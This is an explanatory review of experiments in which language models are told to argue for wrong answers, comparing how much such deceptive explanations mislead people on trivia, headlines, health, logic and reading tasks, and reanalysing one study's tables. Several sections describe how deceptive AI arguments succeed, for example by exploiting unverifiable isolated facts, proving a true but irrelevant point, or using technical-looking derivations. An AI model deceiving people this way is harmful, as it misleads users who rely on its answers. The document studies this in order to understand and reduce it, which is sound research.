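# How the effect of deceptive AI explanations varies with subject and type of task

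## What the deception effect is and how it is measured

A deceptive AI explanation is an argument for a wrong answer, written by an AI system that someone has told or trained to argue for it. These systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they can argue fluently for almost any claim. Some readers adopt the wrong answer. Researchers have measured how often this happens with trivia, news headlines, health claims, physics puzzles and passages of text, and their results vary widely. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) moved people's confidence toward the AI's answer by as much as 48 percentage points, and put the usual shift in similar experiments at 5 to 15 points. Some of this variation comes from how experimenters run the test and what they count, and some may come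 from the subject matter.

In the basic experiment, a participant answers a question, and an AI system then argues for an answer that the experimenters have assigned to it, right or wrong. The participant then answers again. An argument for the correct answer is an honest explanation. Many experimenters also include a bare label, which is a verdict without reasons ("this is false"), to see what the reasons contribute.

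Some experimenters compare each person's second answer with the first, while others compare advised participants with a separate group who get no advice. Comparing with a separate group is more reliable when the AI always argues against the first answer, because people who start with an extreme opinion tend to give a milder one the second time even without advice. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, used a design close to this and caution that their raw before-and-after change is not a clean estimate of persuasion.

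### Four measures

Researchers report at least four different quantities as the effect of deception, all of which can be calculated from shares of correct answers. Let S be solo accuracy, the share of correct answers people give without AI advice. Let H be the share after an honest explanation, D the share after a deceptive explanation, and B the share after a wrong label with no explanation.

Accuracy loss = S − D

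The deception effect is the harm done to someone who consults a deceptive AI system rather than answering alone. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a paid quiz in which participants were 70.2% accurate alone and 55.1% accurate with a deceptive AI, a deception effect of 15.1 percentage points.

Movement gap = (S − D) − (H − S)

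This measure compares how far deceptive explanations move people toward a wrong answer with how far honest explanations move them toward a right one. A positive gap means that deception moves them more. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found a positive gap for news headlines, using ratings from 1 to 5 instead of right and wrong answers. The study counted the absolute size of each change, so a reader whose rating moved away from the AI's verdict also counted as having moved.

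Added effect of the explanation = B − D

A wrong verdict misleads people even without an argument behind it, and this measure isolates what the argument adds. In the headline experiment, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. Jones and colleagues used either a bare hint or a whole conversation to push participants from a correct answer they were confident in toward a wrong one. The hints succeeded 17% of the time and the conversations 42%. The 25-point difference combines the effect of reasons with the effect of being able to talk back.

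Compliance rate under deception = 1 − D

The compliance rate is the share of people who end with the wrong answer that the AI argued for. When a question has two possible answers, it equals (1 − S) plus the accuracy loss, where S is the share of people who answer correctly without help. The formula fails with more answers because some people will choose a wrong answer that the AI never suggested. The compliance rate is the easiest measure to understand, but it is also the easiest to misread because it includes people who would have been wrong without help. Jones and colleagues account for this by comparing the deception's success with a chance baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This baseline assumes that a person who is certain never switches by chance, and that a person with no idea switches half the time.

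### An invented example

Suppose 100 people answer trivia questions and logic problems, each with two possible answers. For each kind, everyone gets one question with no advice, one with an honest explanation, one with a wrong label but no explanation, and one with a deceptive explanation. The numbers below are made up.

| | Trivia | Logic problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct with no advice (S) | 80 | 50 |
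| Correct after an honest explanation (H) | 90 | 85 |
| Correct after a wrong bare label (B) | 55 | 45 |
| Correct after a deceptive explanation (D) | 50 | 35 |
| Accuracy loss (S − D) | 30 | 15 |
| Movement gap (S − D) − (H − S) | 20 | −20 |
| Added effect of the explanation (B − D) | 5 | 10 |
| Compliance rate under deception (100 − D) | 50 | 65 |

Deception is twice as effective on trivia as on logic when measured by accuracy loss, and the movement gap also shows a larger effect on trivia. When measured by the added effect of the explanation, deception is twice as effective on logic, because on trivia the label alone already causes most of the accuracy loss. The compliance rate is also higher on logic, but mostly because half of these people get the logic problem wrong on their own. Two teams could therefore run this same experiment, report one measure each, and publish opposite conclusions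 about which subject is more vulnerable to deception.

### The truth advantage

A related quantity is the truth advantage: how much more often a persuader succeeds when arguing for the correct answer than for a wrong one. With two possible answers it is H − (1 − D). In the invented example it is 40 points for trivia (90 against 50) and 20 for logic (85 against 65). So on trivia the honest persuader wins far more often, and yet the deceptive persuader moves more people, 30 against 10. "The truth has an advantage" and "deception is more persuasive" are both correct descriptions of those numbers. The algebra shows why:

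Movement gap = (2S − 1) − truth advantage

The term 2S − 1 reflects what people already know. A persuader with no influence would still show a truth advantage of that size, because most people would choose the correct answer unaided. In the paid quiz, participants complied with truthful persuasion 88.6% of the time and with deceptive persuasion 45.7% of the time, a difference of 43 points. Solo accuracy was 70.2%, so a persuader with no influence would have produced a difference of about 40 points, and the observed difference is therefore not evidence of strong protection by the truth.

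One way around the problem is to recruit people who are undecided. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Average belief started at 55 on a 100-point scale, which left similar room for belief to rise or fall. In their first experiment, the AI raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Another way is to count only cases in which the participant starts out disagreeing with the AI. Using this method, Jones and colleagues found success rates of 81% for true answers and 71% for false ones. The advantage for true answers was about one point among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, and about 17 points among people who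 were 90% confident. If those estimates hold elsewhere, a truth advantage measured on one subject reflects how sure people were as much as it reflects the subject.

### When the simple arithmetic fails

All these formulas assume that people must choose an answer. If participants may decline, AI advice can also harm those who would have said "I don't know" by leading them to repeat its mistake. Accuracy loss does not measure this harm, because they would not have been correct without the AI either. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about small visual details in films and offered an AI assistant whose advice was nearly always wrong. In their first experiment, participants without the assistant declined to answer 36% of the time, while those with access to it declined 6% of the time.

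When people judge whether an AI's answer is right instead of giving their own, their mistaken trust can be measured in two ways. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that they accept as correct. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust depends heavily on how often the AI errs. Take the trivia column above, and suppose that people accept 50% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. If half of the AI's answers are wrong, false trust is 50 out of 140, or 36%. If one answer in ten is wrong, false trust drops to about 6%, although people still accept 50% of wrong answers.

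### Having an answer key and being able to check

To score any of these measures, experimenters must know the correct answer. To guard against a deceptive explanation, a participant needs a checkable task, meaning one in which they can test the answer with the time, skill and materials at hand. Tasks with a known answer are often not checkable. For example, experimenters can know the year in which a treaty was signed, but a participant who has forgotten it and may not look it up cannot test an AI's claim about it. Anyone with a pencil and a minute can check the claim that 17 × 24 is 408, but most people cannot check it in three seconds without a pencil.

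The literature uses the word "verifiable" for both properties. Liu and colleagues call their trivia verifiable because it has an answer key, but they also told participants not to use web searches or AI tools, with exclusion from the study as the penalty. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, mean that the person making the decision can establish whether the AI's answer is correct. One of their examples is a maze. Finding a route to the exit is slow, but if the AI draws one, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. However, a bad route does not show that no good route exists. Fok and Weld treat checkability as a matter of degree that depends on the person and the explanation as well as the task.

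Their other useful example is the question of where Albert Einstein was born. Readers can answer it at once if they have a highlighted passage from a source they trust, but without the passage they must rely on memory. So we cannot tell from a label such as "trivia" whether participants could check the answer. A finding that people are easily fooled about "verifiable" facts may come from experiments that prevented participants from verifying them.

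The deception effect can disappear when the AI's error is easy to see. In an exploratory analysis in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), participants who saw the explanations that made mistakes most obvious agreed with the AI's wrong answers 0% of the time on average.

### Why solo accuracy limits the effect

A deceptive explanation can lower accuracy only by misleading people who would otherwise have answered correctly. The loss therefore cannot exceed S, the solo accuracy, and the gain from an honest explanation cannot exceed 1 − S. A deceiver who misled everyone would cause a loss of 20 points on a hard question with 20% solo accuracy, but 95 points on an easy question with 95%. Dividing the loss by S partly corrects for this by giving the share of available correct answers that were lost. In the second film experiment, wrong advice without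 payment cut accuracy from 28% to 10%, a loss of 18 points, which is close to the paid quiz's 15. Divided by S, the losses are 64% for the film questions and 22% for the quiz. However, S still includes lucky guesses, and a solo accuracy of 50% on a two-option question may mean that nobody knew the answer.

### What has to match before subject matter gets the credit

If one team reports a large effect on health claims and another reports a small effect on logic problems, readers can attribute the difference to the subject only if seven other conditions match across the two studies.

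- The model and its instructions. When Costello and colleagues told several models to argue for conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead, and belief fell by 14.0. Later training matters as well: Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured effects of 11.8 and 8.6 points for two releases of the same model, GPT-4o.
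- A single message or a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message on political issues.
- Solo accuracy, for the reasons above, and with it people's confidence in their first answers.
- Access to sources. Jones and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, told participants not to look anything up. Results obtained this way need not hold for a person with a search engine open.
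- Time. The political conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted nine minutes on average. Those in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues lasted 1.2 minutes, with a limit of five.
- Payment for correct answers. In the second film experiment, paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones raised accuracy with the AI from 10% to 17%. It also raised solo accuracy, from 28% to 33%, so the loss hardly changed. In the third experiment, with a reminder of the stakes before every question, the loss did shrink, from 17 points to 11.
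- Warnings. Orchinik and Rand found that a short notice, saying that AI systems can be prompted to persuade and may select their facts, cut attitude change by 48%. They tested political topics only and expect that the figure may differ for factual beliefs. Milder warnings are common: Liu and colleagues told participants that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

Jones and colleagues' data suggest that feedback and how often the AI contradicts the participant also matter. In one of their experiments, an AI that argued for a wrong answer after four earlier wrong answers succeeded 48% of the time if participants had received no feedback, and 21% if they had learned the correct answer after each round. An AI that always contradicts the participant has more room to change minds than one that agrees half the time. Few pairs of studies match on all of these conditions, so the most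 informative evidence about subject matter comes from experiments that vary only the kind of question.

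## Why the type of task should matter

Deception should work better on some questions than on others, for at least four reasons. Some right answers are easier to prove, and some wrong answers take less effort to catch. Readers know more about some subjects, and some falsehoods are hard to defend without contradiction. These properties often occur together, as they do in a short sum, but their effects differ when readers get a search engine, a bonus for accuracy or a longer conversation.

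### Demonstrability

The oldest of these ideas comes from research on human groups. Laughlin and Adamopoulos (1980) introduced the term demonstrability for how far a person with the right answer can show others that it is right, and Laughlin and Ellis (1986) applied it to mathematics. As Fok and Weld summarize it, demonstrability has four conditions:

- The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system, such as a vocabulary or the rules of algebra.
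- The problem contains enough information for a solution within that system.
- Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognize a correct solution.
- The member with the right answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

When a group works on a mathematical problem, one member who understands it can usually convince the rest ("truth wins"). On general-knowledge questions, the correct member usually needs support from someone else who knows the answer ("truth-supported wins"). Nobody can derive the capital of Australia, so the best evidence available is a second person who remembers it. Koriat (2012) found that weighting each member's answer by confidence reproduces what groups decide on general-knowledge questions. A language model may therefore mislead people on trivia, because it can sound confident about anything.

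Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave people printed arguments by earlier participants to separate the effect of arguments from that of confidence. In the first experiment, 42 people in Paris solved three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One was to find the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. (The answer is 5 cents, but most people think of 10.) People with a wrong answer switched in 18 of 40 cases after reading an argument for the right one, while people with the right answer switched in 0 of 35 cases after reading an argument for a wrong one.

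The second experiment used a logic puzzle. Paul, who is married, looks at Linda, and Linda looks at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married she is looking at Patrick, and if she is not, Paul is looking at her. Most people think there is no way to tell. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 switched after one argument, and 62 of those could then explain why. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle gave up their answer. In a follow-up, the researchers changed the question so that the same argument no longer worked, and only 1 of 26 people accepted it. People were therefore responding to the logic of the argument and not just its wording.

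This is good evidence that people can tell valid arguments from invalid ones on short logic problems, but weaker evidence that they can resist a deceptive AI. The people who kept their answer had already solved a tricky puzzle, and the argument against them made the obvious mistake, which many had probably considered and rejected. A deceptive AI can invent an error they have never seen. Only about one person in ten solved the marriage puzzle alone, so even a perfect deceiver could have lowered accuracy by only about ten percentage points. Groups also do best when their members share an incentive to get the answer right, according to *Reasoning and Argumentation*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and a deceiver does not have that incentive.

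Even groups do not always choose the correct answer to a mathematical problem. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. The more confident partner's answer was adopted by all 24 pairs in which it was right and by 7 of the 12 in which it was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, point out that few researchers have directly observed how correct members persuade the others. In their data, confidence mattered more than correctness during the discussion, partly because a member who was the only one with the right answer tended to keep quiet when unsure of it.

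Demonstrability also affects how much reasons add to a bare label. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that a counterintuitive correct answer spread through large groups when people could argue for it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. So on logic problems, an honest explanation should help much more than a correct bare label.

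### The cost of checking

People often accept a wrong answer from an AI even when the accompanying explanation would expose the error. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues treat this as a choice between two strategies. A person can engage with the task, either by solving it alone or by checking the AI's reasoning, or can simply rely on the AI. Engaging takes effort but produces more correct answers. If a check always exposes an error and leads to the right answer, a simplified version of the choice is:

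Check if p × v > c

Checking an AI's answer is worthwhile when the chance that the AI is wrong, multiplied by the value of a correct answer, exceeds the cost of checking. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a check is worth 0.2 cents when a correct answer pays 1 cent, and 10 cents when it pays 50. Readers who think the AI is rarely wrong have little reason to check even a claim that is easy to check, which benefits a deceptive AI.

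The researchers tested their account on 731 online workers, using mazes that were 10, 25 or 50 squares wide and had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the AI's choice of exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

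On the largest mazes, highlighting made people less likely to accept a wrong exit. The estimated difference was 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76), apparently in log-odds, which would mean that highlighting cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit by about four fifths. The researchers also expected a reduction on the medium mazes, but the interval included zero. They expected no difference on the smallest mazes and found none, but the interval ran from −1.68 to 2.17, so an effect as large as the one on the largest mazes remains possible.

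Other participants got the same route in words ("left, up, right..."). The directions contained everything they needed to catch the error, but following them took about as much work as solving the maze, and these participants accepted wrong exits about as often as people with no explanation. On the largest mazes, people also accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was 50 cents per maze rather than 1 cent. In a final study, people gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for highlighted routes than for written ones.

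The account has had less success with text. Before the mazes, the same team tried questions about Wikipedia passages, using one paragraph for the easy condition and five for the hard one. They saw no large effect and stopped early. Many participants reported skimming or searching for key words, so five paragraphs may have taken little more effort than one. With harder reading tasks, explanations can take too much effort to check. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos discusses an experiment in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the reading task, so it was easier to accept the AI's answer.

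Fok and Weld make the related argument that explanations in general improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They list 29 results from earlier experiments and ask whether person and AI together did better than either alone. In the five cases where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, the team did better. In 21 of the other 24 it did not. In the remaining three it did, but people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and could easily have classified borderline cases in a way that fit their argument.

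The list does not divide neatly by subject. The five successes include quiz trivia, and the tasks whose explanations did not allow verification include a logical reasoning task. Reading questions appear in both groups.

An explanation can also mislead a reader who verifies every step. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is asked which of three exits has the shortest route and draws a valid route to one of them. A reader can check the whole route without learning whether another exit has a shorter one. They predict that showing routes to all three exits would help, but showing only one would not. A deceptive AI can exploit this by proving something true that does not settle the question.

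Whether people check an AI's suggestion probably depends on more than how much effort checking takes. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions in two studies, one on shortest paths with 264 participants and one on spelling and grammar with 210. A partial explanation leaves the reader more work than a full one, and may help because people have to do some of the thinking themselves.

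### Prior knowledge

Readers who don't look anything up can reject a false claim only if it conflicts with something they already believe. Even tracing a route through a maze requires knowing that the route can't cross walls. On this account, the reader matters more than the subject, since a nurse and an accountant may respond very differently to the same false claim about a drug dose.

Discussion can even do harm when people lack the relevant knowledge. Trouche and colleagues discuss an experiment by Levin and Druyan (1993) in which 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after talking it over. The problem depended on angular speed, which most of them had probably never learned about. (Two points on a turning wheel have the same angular speed, although the outer one travels farther.) To someone without that concept, the arguments for the wrong answer were quite sensible. Health and science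 should offer many similar opportunities for deceptive explanations, because everyday intuitions about the body and the physical world are often wrong.

Deceptive explanations should reduce accuracy most on things that people half know. People who know little have low accuracy even without the AI, so it can't fall much further, and people who are certain are hard to persuade.

### Coherence

A false claim is easier to defend when it contradicts few other facts. Someone who insists that 17 × 4 is 78 must also deny that 34 + 34 is 68, and each further denial is easier to spot. Experiments on physics and logic show that AI persuaders sometimes abandon an answer they cannot defend. A false claim about an isolated fact, such as the year a minor treaty was signed, creates far fewer conflicts.

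Some wrong answers in mathematics have a coherent argument behind them. Trouche and colleagues gave groups of French fifth graders a problem about a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. The profit is €20, since the collector pays €140 and receives €160. The tempting answer is €10, because selling the stamp for €70 and buying it back for €80 feels like a loss that cancels the first gain. Among groups with at least one correct member, 8 of 13 settled on the right answer, compared with 14 of 15 on two other arithmetic problems. The researchers suggest that the correct children could do the sum but could not explain what was wrong with the argument for €10.

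### A false date and a false sum

Take two lies. The first is that Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided newly discovered lands between them, in 1496. They actually signed it in 1494. The second is that 17 × 24 is 418, because 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 78. The correct product is 408.

The answer to a sum is demonstrable because the reader and the AI share the rules of arithmetic, the question contains all the information needed, and an honest adviser could prove the right answer in one line. The year of a treaty can't be worked out from the question, so the reader can only weigh one assertion against another. If demonstrability matters, a deceptive explanation should do more damage when the answer is a date than when it is a sum.

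If a lie's effect depends on how hard it is to check, the false date should do more damage than the other lie when readers have a pencil but no internet access. With a search engine, the difference should mostly disappear. Under severe time pressure, both lies should mislead readers.

Whether prior knowledge helps someone detect a lie depends on the exact lie. Someone who remembers that Columbus first crossed the Atlantic in 1492 has a reason to doubt that the treaty dates from 1484, but no reason to doubt 1496. Anyone who knows how to multiply can detect the false product, 78, although it has the right last digit and looks about the right size.

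The coherence account predicts that the difference between arithmetic and history will grow as the conversation continues. An AI that has to keep justifying 17 × 4 = 78 must make simpler and simpler false statements, which are easier for readers to check. If it has to justify the false date 1496 instead, it can invent two years of negotiations, and few readers would know enough to object. Readers who see only one short message mostly don't benefit from arithmetic being easier to check, because the AI doesn't have to keep justifying its answer.

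Applied to the five kinds of task, the accounts predict deception effects of roughly these sizes:

| Task | Demonstrability | Cost of checking | Prior knowledge | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | Large | Large without look-ups, small with them | Largest for half-known facts | Large for isolated facts |
| News headlines | Large | Large unless other reports are at hand | Large for unfamiliar stories | Large for minor events |
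| Health and science claims | Large for lay readers | Large, since checking means reading studies | Large where intuition misleads | Moderate, since few readers see the conflicts |
| Logic and mathematics | Small | Small for short problems, large for long ones | Small for people who know the method | Small |
| Reading comprehension | Small with the passage at hand | Grows with the effort of finding the evidence | Depends on reading skill more than outside facts | Small if other sentences contradict the lie |

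If deceptive explanations worked well on trivia and badly on short logic problems, that result would fit all four columns, so it would show that the task matters but not why.

### When a technical argument looks checkable

There is also a case for the opposite prediction. A technical derivation may persuade people because it looks like something they could check, even though they never do. Consider this proof that 2 = 1:

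1. Let a = b, where neither is zero.
2. Then a² = ab.
3. Subtract b²: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factor: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
5. Divide by (a − b): a + b = b.
6. Since a = b, this gives 2b = b, so 2 = 1.

The error is in step 5, which divides by zero. Readers look for it because the conclusion is absurd. If the same mistake led to a plausible value for the strength of a beam, many readers would have no reason to look. In a forty-line derivation, finding the mistake might take longer than solving the problem from scratch.

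The maze experiments support half of this prediction. People with written directions often failed to catch the error, even though the directions contained all they needed. But they accepted wrong exits about as often as people with no explanation, so the directions did not seem to add credibility, perhaps because they lack the prestige of equations. In a study cited by Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, empty explanations raised trust in a recommender system almost as much as real ones.

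### Observations that would separate the accounts

Several experiments could tell these explanations apart:

- Give half the participants a search engine. If cost is what matters, deception about trivia should become much less effective, while short logic problems should change little. Demonstrability also allows for this, because a trusted source supplies the missing information. If the effect depends on what people already know, access should make little difference.
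- Keep the logic the same and vary the length of the proof. Demonstrability predicts similar results as long as readers understand every step and have enough time. If effort is the obstacle, longer proofs should deceive more people, and a larger bonus should reduce the effect.
- Match questions from different subjects on solo accuracy and confidence. If the differences between subjects disappear, prior knowledge is the likely explanation.
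- Write passages about an invented country, so that nobody has outside knowledge, and vary how many other sentences a false answer contradicts. The coherence account predicts that answers with more contradictions will fail more often, especially when readers can question the AI.
- Present the same wrong answer to a mathematical problem as a bare label, with a short argument in plain words, and with a long derivation containing an obvious error. If the derivation persuades the most people, and removing the error makes no difference, they are responding to its form. Recording how long they spend on each line would help to show whether they tried to check it.

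## Trivia and news headlines in one experiment

Danry and colleagues tested both news headlines and trivia, using the same AI model and procedure. Their 2025 paper discusses only the results for headlines, as does MIT Media Lab's summary for general readers, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). The trivia results, which appear in the supplementary tables, show that a wrong verdict misled people more on trivia than on headlines. The argument behind the verdict seems to have mattered more on headlines, but the evidence for that is weak.

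### The design

The researchers recruited US citizens online and randomly assigned 589 of them to headlines and 610 to trivia. Each person rated 20 statements on a slider from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system labeled the statement, and the person could change the rating. About half of each group saw only the label, and the rest also saw an explanation. The AI was wrong about half the time. Participants earned $10.82 an hour and learned only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive.

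GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote the explanations. The researchers first showed it 12 examples, taken from fact-checks by the news site PolitiFact for the headlines and from an online quiz list for the trivia. GPT-3 then completed the sentence "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because..." for each statement. The researchers filtered the output for relevance and repetition and checked it by hand, which left one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines and 28 trivia statements. The trivia statements came from the same quiz list, which the British edition of *Cosmopolitan* published, according to Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues in *deceptive-ai*, the project's public data repository.

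One trivia statement was that the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators, which is true. The deceptive explanation was that it has only 44. One false headline was that Planned Parenthood, which runs reproductive health clinics, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a bus tour the organization was supposedly planning for a different campaign.

Testing trivia and news headlines in one experiment holds constant most of the conditions that usually differ between studies, including the model, prompts, interface, pay and length of contact with the AI. The experiment did not match the trivia statements and headlines on how plausible they were or how sure people were of their first ratings.

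### Average ratings after each kind of advice

Danry and colleagues report their main results as regression coefficients, which are amounts to add or subtract for each feature of the case. The regression has eight coefficients for eight combinations of statement and advice, so adding the relevant ones gives the average final rating for each combination. False headlines with a correct label had an average final rating of 1.68. A wrong label adds 0.71, for an average of 2.39. Adding a deceptive explanation to the wrong label changes the average by −0.07 (the coefficient for any explanation) and +0.32 (the extra amount for a deceptive one), for an average of 2.64.

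| Advice | False headlines | False trivia | True headlines | True trivia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct bare label | 1.68 | 2.29 | 3.62 | 3.81 |
| Honest explanation | 1.61 | 2.27 | 3.77 | 3.90 |
| Wrong bare label | 2.39 | 3.48 | 2.61 | 2.43 |
| Deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 3.47 | 2.36 | 2.25 |

With a wrong label, people rated false trivia (3.48) well above true trivia (2.43). For headlines, the wrong label nearly eliminated the difference between false (2.39) and true (2.61), and the deceptive explanation led people to rate false headlines above true ones.

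The next table shows the differences between rows. Deception raises belief in false statements and lowers belief in true ones.

| Comparison | False headlines | False trivia | True headlines | True trivia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong label against correct label | +0.71 | +1.19 | −1.01 | −1.38 |
| Deceptive explanation against wrong label | +0.25 | −0.01 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| Deceptive against honest explanation | +1.03 | +1.20 | −1.41 | −1.65 |

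Some of these figures differ from those in the paper's text because the text treats single coefficients as whole effects. For false headlines, it gives 0.32 as the amount that the explanation adds, but the direct comparison with a wrong label gives 0.25. For true headlines, according to the text, wrong labels lowered belief by 1.72 points and explanations by another 0.72, but those numbers are adjustments to the coefficients for false headlines. The whole effects are 1.01 and 0.25.

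Which subject was more vulnerable depends on the measure. Wrong labels had a larger effect on trivia, and the whole gap between deceptive and honest explanations was also larger there. Deceptive explanations added more to the label's effect for headlines, though the two subjects were close on true statements (0.25 and 0.18).

Measuring the accuracy loss requires a rating made without advice, which these comparisons don't include. The 1.19 points for false trivia combine the harm of a wrong label with the benefit of a correct one. If trivia players follow any label more readily than news readers do, both effects are larger for them, and the table can't show how much of the gap is harm. Participants rated every statement before seeing the AI's verdict, so anyone with the repository's files could calculate the accuracy loss for both subjects.

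### Which differences could be chance

The standard errors printed beside the coefficients allow a rough test of whether the two subjects differ. Different people rated each subject, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Dividing the difference by this standard error gives z, which would rarely exceed about 2 by chance.

For wrong labels on false statements, the coefficient is 1.19 for trivia and 0.71 for headlines, each with a standard error of 0.10. Chance alone would produce a difference this large (0.48, z of about 3.4) less than once in a thousand experiments, so the label had a larger effect on these trivia statements than on these headlines.

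The result for explanations is much less clear. The extra coefficient for a deceptive explanation is 0.32 on headlines (standard error 0.12), which is statistically significant, and 0.01 on trivia (0.15), which is not. This doesn't establish that explanations matter more for headlines than for trivia, because the difference between the two coefficients has a z of only about 1.6, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine. The 95% interval for trivia runs from about −0.28 to 0.30, so the data are compatible with an effect on trivia nearly as large as the one on headlines. The corresponding adjustments for true statements (−0.72 and −0.28) also don't differ clearly (z of about 1.5).

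The full gap between deceptive and honest explanations was also larger for trivia than for news headlines, but only by 0.17 on false statements. The estimate for news headlines alone has a standard error of 0.14, so the z-score for that difference can't exceed about 1.2.

Even the clear result about labels comes from few statements. Only 11 of the 28 headlines were false, and many of those were implausible, such as "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO". The false trivia included common misconceptions, such as the idea that SOS stands for "Save Our Ship". The regression allows for differences between individual statements, but standard errors from this kind of regression are often too small when there are so few statements. More believable false headlines might have given results closer to those for trivia.

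### Mislabeled columns

Some of the paper's other tables contain errors that matter for comparing the two subjects. The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones, comes from a table of how far people moved the slider. The table lists the gap between deceptive and honest explanations as 0.29 points under "News Headlines" and 0.40 points under "Trivia Items", but the text gives the same two figures for false headlines and true headlines.

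The text is almost certainly right. The columns contain 2,336 and 3,664 ratings, a total of 6,000, which matches the 20 ratings given by each of the 300 people who saw explanations of headlines. The first column has 39% of the ratings, the same as the percentage of headlines that were false. The published tables therefore contain no movement gap for trivia, and a reader who trusts the headings would wrongly conclude that the gap is larger for trivia than for headlines.

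Another table gives an average trivia rating of 0.35 for false statements after an honest explanation, although the lowest possible rating is 1. It also lists 6,000 trivia ratings, but the 311 people who saw explanations of trivia would have given 6,220. Both problems also appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024).

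This column may actually show changes in accuracy on headlines. If so, honest explanations would have improved ratings by 0.35 points on false headlines and 0.53 on true ones, close to the average slider movements of 0.39 and 0.54 in the other table. Deceptive explanations would have worsened ratings by 0.44 and 0.67 respectively. Averaged over all headlines, that decline is about 14.5% of the scale's range, close to the 14-percentage-point loss of accuracy on headlines that the paper reports.

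If this reading is correct, the title's claim is much weaker than it looks. Deceptive explanations would have moved people toward the AI's verdict only 0.09 and 0.14 points more than honest ones did, about a third of the published gaps. The rest would come from people who moved away from a deceptive explanation, which the study also counted as movement. However, this reading implies that first ratings were already about 0.2 points less accurate on the headlines that later got deceptive explanations, and random assignment should have prevented that. The raw ratings could show whether the reading is correct.

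The table used to rebuild the averages looks sound. It has exactly 20 ratings per participant, and its gaps of 1.03 and 1.41 for headlines match a separate regression in the paper.

### The 2022 pilot

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing as honest* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022), an earlier pilot by the same team, reached the more modest conclusion that deceptive explanations were no more convincing than honest ones. The pilot had 128 participants and 14 headlines, and did not test trivia or labels without explanations. It reported accuracy before and after the explanations, giving more credit for correct ratings made with confidence.

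| | Before | After an honest explanation | After a deceptive explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True headlines | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |
| False headlines | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |

In the pilot, GPT-3's honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 points, averaged over true and false headlines, and its deceptive ones lowered it by about 24. The size of the change depended more on whether the explanation supported a verdict of "true" or "false" than on whether it was honest. For "true" verdicts, honest explanations raised accuracy by 31 points and deceptive ones lowered it by 37. For "false" verdicts, the rise was 17 points and the fall was 11.

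The larger experiment did not repeat this pattern. Its biggest slider movements, 0.94 points on average, came from deceptive arguments that true headlines were false. The pilot used only 14 headlines, so its pattern may have come from the particular statements.

Some participants in the pilot were also told that the explanations came from a human fact-checker, and others that they came from an AI. The stated source made no detectable difference to accuracy (56.1% and 57.6%) or trust, so the results may be weak evidence about attitudes to AI in particular.

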